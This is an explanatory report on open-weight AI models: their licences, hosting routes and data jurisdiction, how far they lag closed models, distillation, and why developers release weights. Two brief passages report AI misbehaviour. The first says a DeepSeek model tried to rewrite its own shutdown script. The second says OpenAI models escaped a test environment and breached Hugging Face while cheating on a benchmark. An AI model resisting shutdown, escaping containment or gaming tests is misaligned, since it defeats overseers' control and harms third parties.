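# Open-weight AI models: release strategies and adoption under differing trust in providers' countries

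## What is an open-weight model, and how does it reach its users?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or a paid interface. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, the best-performing American models in 2026 are all closed, while the largest and strongest open-weight models are, with a few exceptions, Chinese. A company that wants to run a strong model on its own machines will therefore usually be considering a Chinese one.

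Such a company may send its documents to a server in China every day, or it may copy one very large set of files and never contact the developer again. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, offers the same model both ways.

### What a download gives and what it withholds

A language model produces text one token at a time, each about three quarters of an English word. The software converts the prompt into tokens and runs them through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying by numbers called weights. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

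Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In an account of its methods, DeepSeek divides training into pre-training, on a huge body of general text, and "optimization training", on question-and-answer pairs that mostly come from its own research team.

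DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in preview in April 2026 and in final form in August, has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the model's entry in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. Anyone can download the trained weights and the code to run them, and DeepSeek also publishes a technical report. Users can then run the model offline, examine its internal workings, or train it further on other data. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme chose Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base for its flagship language model.

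DeepSeek keeps the training text private. In its model card, the information sheet that accompanies a release, DeepSeek (2026) divides the pre-training data into public material from the internet and licensed material from third parties, but lists neither. The company has disclosed slightly more about an earlier model, V3. In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and says it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of pre-training. Outsiders cannot check this account without the pages. They also cannot rebuild the model, which would require the data, the full training recipe and a great deal of computing power.

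Open-source software comes with its source code, so a programmer can read it, change it and rebuild it. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many people would call an AI model open-source only if its developer shared the training data and training code as well as the weights, which few developers do. DeepSeek calls its models open-source, as does much of the press, but by this stricter usage they are open-weight.

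Openness varies by release, even within the same company. OpenAI initially withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and published them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed, then released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in 2025. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

### Three kinds of licence

Each download comes with a licence, and licences differ a lot in what they let a business do with the model. The simplest are permissive licences, chiefly the MIT License and Apache 2.0, which let a company use, modify and redistribute the model, including in products it sells. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent grant, which reduces the risk of a lawsuit over patented techniques in the model. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, Meinhardt and colleagues note. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License,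 which it has also used for V4.

Custom licences add commercial limits. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K2 model in 2025 under a modified MIT License that requires a company to credit the model if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. This condition is mild, and very few businesses will ever meet the threshold. Moonshot's licence for the later K3 is more restrictive. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but put the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence, so a buyer can't assume that the terms of one Qwen model apply to another.

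Research-only licences are the most restrictive. Alibaba released the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 under one in 2024. A company could download the model and experiment with it but not build a product on it.

It is also unclear how enforceable any of these licences is. An open-source licence gives permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, but the law has not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights. RedMonk points out that if it does not, licences based on copyright would have no legal basis. This matters little to someone using a model under a permissive licence, but more to a developer trying to enforce a custom one.

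### Four routes from the same weights to a user

A person or company can use DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's app, through its paid interface for software developers (an API), through another company that hosts the weights, or by running the weights on hardware they own or rent (self-hosting).

| Route | Who holds the user's data | Whose law applies | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek, in China | Chinese law for the contract; the user's local consumer and data law also applies, but is hard to enforce | DeepSeek |
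| DeepSeek's paid interface | DeepSeek, and the business that built the product | Chinese law between DeepSeek and that business; local law between the business and its customers | DeepSeek |
| An American host, such as Microsoft | The host, usually in a region the customer picks | The host's contract, American law, and the law of the region | The host |
| Self-hosting | The user | The user's own | The user, or the owner of rented hardware |

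One Chinese company runs the DeepSeek app and controls its users' data. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names Hangzhou DeepSeek as the data controller, the party legally responsible for personal data, and states that it collects, processes and stores that data in China. It may share the data with law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Under the terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated in March, mainland Chinese law governs disputes, and users can sue in the court for the company's registered office. DeepSeek may suspend or end the service, and it does not guarantee that the service will stay available in any given country. It may also use conversations to improve its technology unless the user turns that setting off.

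Signing those terms does not cancel a European user's rights under European data law, and DeepSeek has appointed a representative in the EU. But the data go straight from the user to China without passing through a European branch, and the Chinese company is the only controller, as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains. A European regulator therefore has a claim but no local company to enforce it against.

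Through the paid interface, a software firm sends its customers' questions to DeepSeek and shows the answers inside its own product. In its terms for developers, DeepSeek (2025) again chooses Chinese law and reserves the right to suspend accounts, in this case without notice. It also makes the software firm responsible for telling its customers how it handles their data and for obtaining their consent or finding another legal basis. DeepSeek's own privacy policy does not cover those customers. Someone using a travel site's chatbot may therefore be sending text to DeepSeek without knowing it, and has to rely on the travel site to tell them.

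Both of these routes depend on DeepSeek's servers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model* reported that an outage in October 2026 left the servers unreachable for about five hours, and that some experts blamed a shortage of computing power.

Once the weights are public, though, other companies can run the model. Microsoft offers DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its Azure cloud, using its own servers and its own contract. The model has no contact with services that DeepSeek operates. Microsoft commits not to make customers' prompts or the model's answers available to model suppliers, and not to train models on them without permission. Microsoft has most of the powers DeepSeek would have if it ran the model itself. It filters prompts and answers for harmful content, may select samples for review (by software first, sometimes by its employees) and can limit or suspend a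 customer whose use looks abusive.

A customer in Frankfurt who uses DeepSeek this way runs a Chinese model through an American host, on European servers if it picks the right setting. By default, Microsoft processes the data in the customer's chosen geography, but under the "Global" setting it may process the data anywhere it runs the model. The customer now depends on an American company instead of a Chinese one, which is an improvement only for those who trust American providers more. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly note that countries seeking "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can run under their own control, remain dependent if they use an open model on a foreign firm's cloud.

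The company that lists a model in its catalogue may not be the one that runs it. Microsoft's catalogue includes a version of a smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, that another American company, Fireworks AI, runs. Microsoft warns in the *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Flash* entry that customer data will leave its systems and that its commitments on where data stay do not apply.

American cloud providers do this regularly. On 10 February 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced six new open-weight models, all from Chinese developers (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). In *Let AI Power Your Global Ambitions*, AWS makes the same two promises as Microsoft, that data stay in the customer's region and that AWS does not share them with the models' makers.

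Users who host the model themselves don't need an outside hosting company either. They download the weights from a public site such as Hugging Face, start a server program with a few commands and send prompts to that machine, so the prompts don't have to leave the building. The MIT License doesn't specify a governing law or court, and DeepSeek cannot revoke access to files on someone else's disk. DeepSeek has made self-hosting easier over time. In October 2026 it also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models at scale, which works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*.

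Flagship models are hard to self-host because of their size. At one byte per weight, V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, far more memory than any single chip has, so a self-hoster needs a server with several expensive accelerators. The model uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces the computation but not the memory needed. RedMonk judges Moonshot's K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, impractical to run locally. Many who could legally self-host a flagship model will instead rent one from a cloud provider or use a smaller model.

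Self-hosters also have to replace the safety filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers, because those do not come with the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Other risks from the maker may be in the weights themselves, and changing the host does not remove those.

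The four routes may also stop offering the same model. ChinaTechNews reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for offering each model online and for releasing it for download. A future DeepSeek model could therefore be available only in the app and the paid interface. Governments can also close routes. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October 2026 order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts both DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Because the order covers the models, moving the weights to an American server does not avoid the restriction.

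### How DeepSeek R1 made the provider's country a public question

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Its quality and apparently low development cost alarmed investors who had bet on American companies' lead. A week later Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in a day, the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, compared the moment to 1957, the year of Sputnik, in testimony to the US House of Representatives, and argued that the country again risked falling behind a strategic competitor.

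Ordinary people were also using the chatbot run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies in *DeepSeek* (2025) that the privacy policy gave DeepSeek broad rights to exploit user data and that all personal data went to servers in China. Lithuania's data protection authority, the SDPI, urged caution for the same reason. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the app, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek.

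Meanwhile, American cloud companies were adding the same model to their catalogues. Microsoft put R1 on Azure before the end of January (Outlook Business, *Deepseek's AI model goes live on OpenAI investor Microsoft's cloud service, Azure*), and Amazon followed in March with a version it fully managed. Both the early restrictions and the cloud hosting made sense, because the restrictions were mostly about where the app sent people's data, and a copy on Azure sends nothing to Hangzhou. But public debate rarely separated the app from the weights, and buyers may not either. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek may refuse the app but accept the model on an American cloud, or may refuse anything Chinese. Similarly, a European who distrusts American providers has to decide whether a Chinese model on a local server is better or worse than a closed American one.

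Three questions follow. Will developers keep releasing strong models when they earn nothing directly from downloads and anyone can host the models in competition with them? How much does trust in a provider's country, whether China or the United States, determine what companies and consumers adopt? And what does the long contest between open-source and proprietary software suggest about how the contest between open-weight and closed models will go?

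## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

A company that picks an open-weight model over the best closed one gives up some capability. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a level a closed model has reached. Estimates from 2026 run from about two months to about ten. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was about two months behind on one set of tests and eight on another.

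### Months behind and points behind

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a single scale, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index combines results on hard tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each open-weight model that scored higher than every open-weight model before it, the paper finds the earliest closed model with at least that score. The lag is the open model's release date minus the closed model's.

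The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the model scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 103 days (3.4 months) earlier, on 5 March. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, 9 points more than GLM-5.2.

The lag in months is the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, and it doesn't predict when an open-weight model will reach 60. The gap in points is closer to what a buyer loses by choosing GLM-5.2 today. A sudden leap by closed developers would widen the gap in points at once but barely change the lag in months.

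*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Three months is short by past standards: yaroslavvb's figure for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, is 9.8 months. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 18-point gap is twice the gap in June, although Artificial Analysis had since revised the index in a way that somewhat lowered the Chinese models' relative standing.

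An open-weight model's lag behind closed models is shortest on its release day. A month after its release, GLM-5.2 still matched GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was by then 4.4 months old. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. The gap often does look small when measured at those releases.

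### What the main estimates found

The research institute Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by measuring the lag on every day of a period and averaging the results. Its index combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). In October 2025 it estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months for the year so far, with an average gap of 8 points on the index.

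For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range of roughly 148 to 159 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates every score each time, and treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

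That rule is generous, since the average lag would be six months if Epoch required the open-weight model's best-guess score to be higher. Epoch likens the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore best read as the low end of what Epoch's data support.

The US government estimates a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

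CAISI scores models with a method used for school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when θ and δ match. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

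CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, which invites some suspicion. But it settled its list of tests before it saw the results. It also ran DeepSeek's model on servers it rented and reproduced the company's published GPQA score, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the model's poor results. Outsiders can't repeat the full assessment because some of the tests are private.

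Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag only in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. Breaking fully into one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since developers can't recall published weights.

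In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's own figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two estimates come from different tests, so the higher number doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

The measured gap depends on the tests used, which is clearest when several groups measure the same model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, but on cyber tasks it matched one from February 2026.

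| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| All cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Tests in all fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

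### Why the estimates disagree

Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble them. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, its V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI found much the same on public tests, with V4-Pro scoring 90% on GPQA and Opus 4.6 scoring 91%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 63%.

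A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on an online forum, found the same split. It measured how long open-weight models took to pass each score threshold after a closed model had passed it. The lag was 8 to 10 months on eight private tests and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. The data are patchy, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the initial decisions about which results to keep, but the finding agrees with CAISI's, which came from a different method. Buyers should probably give the private figures more weight, because their own work isn't in the models' training data either.

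The gap also depends on the type of task, even among private tests. It has closed on high-school competition mathematics, where V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one test, but it remains on long tasks that a model must carry out alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the most extreme case. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described it as a rival to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks before its release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei sells closed models, but test results supported his claim about cyber capabilities more than the headlines did. In UK AISI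 and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to build a working exploit from a known browser flaw, it never gained full control, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

In their joint tests, the two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, which may refuse to help with attacks, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. For someone who wants help with attacks, the practical lag could therefore be shorter than the measured one.

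The gap between the best models inside the laboratories is probably larger than the gap between the best ones on sale. Every lag is measured from a public release, but closed developers hold some models back for months and may never sell others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and puts the equivalent delay for Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days. Chinese developers also spend time testing models before release, so adding these delays to the lag in full would overstate it.

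### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that open-weight models catch up faster in each new era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they say began the agentic era in November 2025.

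Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure depends on which model is taken as the start of that era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Closed developers have also sped up. By the same count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. An open-weight developer can therefore match the first model of an era sooner and still be just as far behind the newest closed model.

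Epoch's averages suggest the lag has widened slightly, from three months to four, and the forum analysis found it growing since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. UK AISI found the lag in cyber capabilities shrinking, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put the general lag at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated within a range of several months since 2025 better than a steady trend in either direction.

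### How much distillation helps

The short lag is a little surprising, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One likely reason for it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without paying for the experiments that made those answers possible. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

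Distillation does not need much data. Epoch cites a case in which about 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The benefit is harder to measure. When developers distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models, the results implied a severalfold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA and a more than hundredfold saving on MATH, a set of competition problems. This large difference suggests that the gains are partly limited to certain tasks. They also shrink with the size of the student model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on GPQA, against 72% for R1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%.

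Broader evidence suggests that distillation saves less compute. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it. Reasoning skills also require a lot of trial-and-error training, which developers have to run themselves.

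Distillation may also distort the measured lag. Epoch warns that distilled models can do better on particular benchmarks than they do in general. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits.

Closed developers have begun to restrict access. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and that closed models increasingly hide their step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. It estimates that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to about nine. That figure is a guess. Chinese companies were also losing access to rented chips at the time, so even if the lag did reach nine months, that wouldn't show how much distillation had been helping them.

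By Epoch's reasoning, a developer that lost access completely would need several times more compute to reach the same level, or would reach it later. It could still copy methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. The venture capital firm Sequoia, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies but not to end it, because they could distill from each new Western model. A closed developer could prevent distillation only by keeping its best models off the market or selling them to a few chosen customers, and it would then lose the revenue that funds the next one.

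## Why would a company give its model away?

DeepSeek paid to train V4-Pro, but the MIT License lets Microsoft sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. A company that accepts those terms expects to earn the money back elsewhere or thinks it had few sales to lose. Which reason applies depends largely on what else the company sells.

### What the developer gets back

Cars and petrol are complements, meaning that people buy them together, so cheap petrol helps to sell cars. In *Strategy Letter V*, Spolsky (2002) used this idea to explain why profit-seeking companies were paying programmers to write free software. He argued that a company should push the price of its product's complements as low as it can, because demand for the product then rises. IBM, for example, published the specifications of its PC so that other firms would compete to make cheap add-ins. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern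 thinks Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Nvidia mainly sells chips, and every AI model needs chips, so Nvidia has a chance to sell more systems whenever more people build things with AI. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview from January 2026, Catanzaro calls Nvidia's open models "a business decision". He is one of three vice-presidents who run the project, called Nemotron, which has more than 500 technical staff. Nvidia also has to train large models itself to find out which number formats and network designs its next chips should speed up, because customers such as Meta keep their own costly findings secret. It could learn just as much from models it kept private, so it publishes them to grow the market.

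Nvidia may also have a defensive reason. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models, because none of them is then strong enough to develop its own chips.

For Alibaba, the complement is cloud computing. Alibaba (2026) told investors in August that adoption of its open Qwen models was creating opportunities for cloud sales. It reported 3 billion downloads, more than 300,000 derivatives, and quarterly revenue of $7.1 billion from cloud and computing services, up 45% on a year earlier. It did not say how many of its cloud customers had started with a download. Customers can also rent Qwen from other clouds, so Alibaba pays for the training but shares the benefit with its competitors. Spolsky criticised Sun Microsystems for a worse version of this mistake: Sun sold computers but promoted Java, which made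 it easier to run the same program on other companies' computers. Nvidia has less of this problem because most of the competing clouds buy its chips.

A free model can also hold down a competitor's prices. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta wants AI inside its own products, so it lost few sales by giving its Llama models away, and OpenAI finds it harder to charge high prices when a decent alternative is free. Spolsky similarly explains Netscape's decision to open its browser code as an attempt to stop Microsoft from controlling the market, but admits that Netscape's managers may have had no such plan. It is just as easy to read too much strategy into Meta's releases, and its 2026 model, Muse Spark, has no downloadable weights.

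Companies that buy AI benefit from lower prices. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in defence of open-weight models, argues that they let businesses avoid paying top prices for every task. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Many of them use AI in their own products or sell something that goes with it, such as chips or cloud services. Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, is not on the list. OpenAI is, so commercial interest doesn't explain every signature.

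A little-known developer, as DeepSeek was before R1, can release a model to gain users and learn from what they do with it. Outsiders can also be very good at improving a model. Habibi (2025) notes in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that two models other developers built on Meta's Llama came close to GPT-4, or slightly beat it, on tests of mathematics and coding. The original developer benefits less from this work than the maintainers of a program like Linux do, because outsiders don't edit the released weights themselves. They publish training data, recipes and bug reports, which the developer and everyone else can use in their next models.

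Publishing a model may also help with hiring. Habibi cites earlier research that lists displaying technical skill as one reason firms open their software. A startup such as Moonshot probably gains more from this than Google does, since an engineer who has never heard of the company can download its model and judge the work. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley to show students CUDA, the company's new system for programming its chips. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, tried it and is now a vice-president at Nvidia. His story is only suggestive, since he is one person and CUDA is a programming tool, not a model. Jamison and Yu's estimate of the benefits of openness doesn't separate hiring from other benefits.

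The last motive is to reach buyers who would never send their data to the developer's servers. A German hospital that refuses to send patient records to Hangzhou can still run DeepSeek's model on its own machines. DeepSeek earns nothing directly from the hospital, but it doesn't lose a sale, because the hospital would never have paid for its hosted service. A developer can also sell to such customers. Jamison and Yu cite Mistral, a French developer that earns money from enterprise deployments. Microsoft adds in its letter that buyers want to avoid dependence on a single provider, which could matter even to a company that trusts its provider today.

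### What release costs

The most direct cost is lost sales. The developer can still charge for its own service, but it has to compete with hosts that got the model for free and have no training costs to recover. This is presumably why Alibaba and Moonshot put commercial restrictions on their largest models. Release does save some money, because the developer no longer has to run the model for everyone who wants it. That matters to a company like DeepSeek if it really is short of computing power.

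Lost sales hurt more in AI than in ordinary software. Artzi points out that open-source software depends mainly on contributed labour, while training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy. Someone has to pay for the hardware and energy each time a model is trained.

Competitors can also study a released model's design, train the model further, and distil from it for as long as they like, because a developer can't restrict access to weights it has published.

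Misuse is the most debated drawback of releasing a model's weights. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can change the model for all its users at once. Dario Amodei argues that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft concedes this in its letter and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Axios also quotes Nvidia's response that the risks are not unique to open systems.

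Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The harm did not depend on anyone publishing weights, which supports Nvidia's position. But Artzi notes that Hugging Face had a company to hold responsible, which it might not have had if a stranger had been running a modified download.

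Misuse of a model hurts its developer only through lawsuits, regulation or damage to the company's reputation, and only if someone traces the harm back to the model. Most of the harm falls on other people, so misuse probably counts for less in a company's decision than it would in a government's.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that two companies are each deciding whether to release a model, with numbers invented for illustration. The leader earns 100 by selling access to its closed model. If it released the weights, rival hosts would take most of those sales and leave it with 40, but it would gain 45 elsewhere, for example from cloud services. The follower earns only 20 from its weaker model. If it released the weights, it would also keep 40% of its sales, or 8, and gain the same 45.

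| Company | Earns if closed | Keeps after release | Gains elsewhere | Total after release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 | Stay closed |
| Follower | 20 | 8 | 45 | 53 | Release |
| Follower after winning paying customers | 90 | 36 | 45 | 81 | Stay closed |

The gain from release is the same in every row, but each company puts a different amount at risk. If a company earns R while closed, keeps a share s of that after release and gains G elsewhere, it does better to release when sR + G is greater than R, or when R is less than G/(1 − s). With a gain of 45 and a share of 40%, the threshold is 75. A follower whose paid service grows to earn more than 75 will want to keep its next model closed, even if it is as enthusiastic about openness as before. It can't take back the models it has already released, but it can choose again with each new one.

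The result depends on the share that the developer keeps. If a restrictive licence let the leader keep 70 of its 100, release would bring in 115 and the leader would choose it. If rival hosts took everything, the tipping point would fall to 45. The example also assumes that both companies gain the same 45, which favours the follower, since a stronger model would normally attract more attention and cloud customers.

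Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as a competitive strategy and expects it to remain important and perhaps expand. This could hold even if companies close their models once they succeed, as long as new followers keep releasing open ones.

### Do leaders stay closed, and do outsiders respond?

Habibi tested the first half of the example on 86 language models. The study compared each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with that of the best open model at the time. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model if its lead was 10 points larger (out of 100). The model's absolute score made almost no difference. This is a correlation across a small number of models, but it is what we would expect if companies with more to sell are more reluctant to give it away.

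Company size mattered too. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely than others to release a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers. Habibi's theory offers an explanation. A small firm has few products that would benefit if outsiders improved its model, so it prefers to sell access. A firm that owned nearly all products using AI could make the improvements alone. A big firm between these extremes gains most from outside help, because it has many products but only a modest share of the total. The 86 models are only a rough test of this, because three companies stand in for all large ones.

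Habibi also tested whether outsiders respond to a release. Meta introduced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023 and gave researchers the weights. Habibi counted the weekly contributions that about 6,400 language-model researchers made on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared them with those of about 4,800 people who had worked on popular GitHub projects unrelated to AI. The study measured each person's activity against their own average before the release and left out Meta's employees.

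The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then rose for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi estimates an increase of 40% to 140% compared with the other group, depending on the method and the period. Language model research was very active in early 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. To exclude GPT-4's effect, Habibi repeated the analysis using only data from before its release and found a smaller but still sizeable increase.

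Some of the increase may still have other causes. The researchers were already becoming more active before the release, and Habibi had no data on which of them used LLaMA. Contributions to public projects rose by about 37%, mostly among academics, with no clear change among people in industry. The study also doesn't show what Meta got in return, and more research on language models helps every company that builds them.

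### How much of the return comes later?

Jamison and Yu try to estimate the return to the developer, using monthly Hugging Face data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. They score each model's openness between 0 and 1 by averaging six items, such as its licence and how much its developer discloses about the training data. They measure adoption by the number of derivatives other people make each month.

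Jamison and Yu's calculation has three steps, and the first is to estimate how quality and openness affect adoption. More open models attract more derivatives, but the effect weakens as quality rises. It reaches zero at about 0.43 on their quality scale, and the best model in the data scores 0.575. For the strongest models, more openness went with less adoption. They suggest that these models are too large for most people to run, so being able to download them freely helps less.

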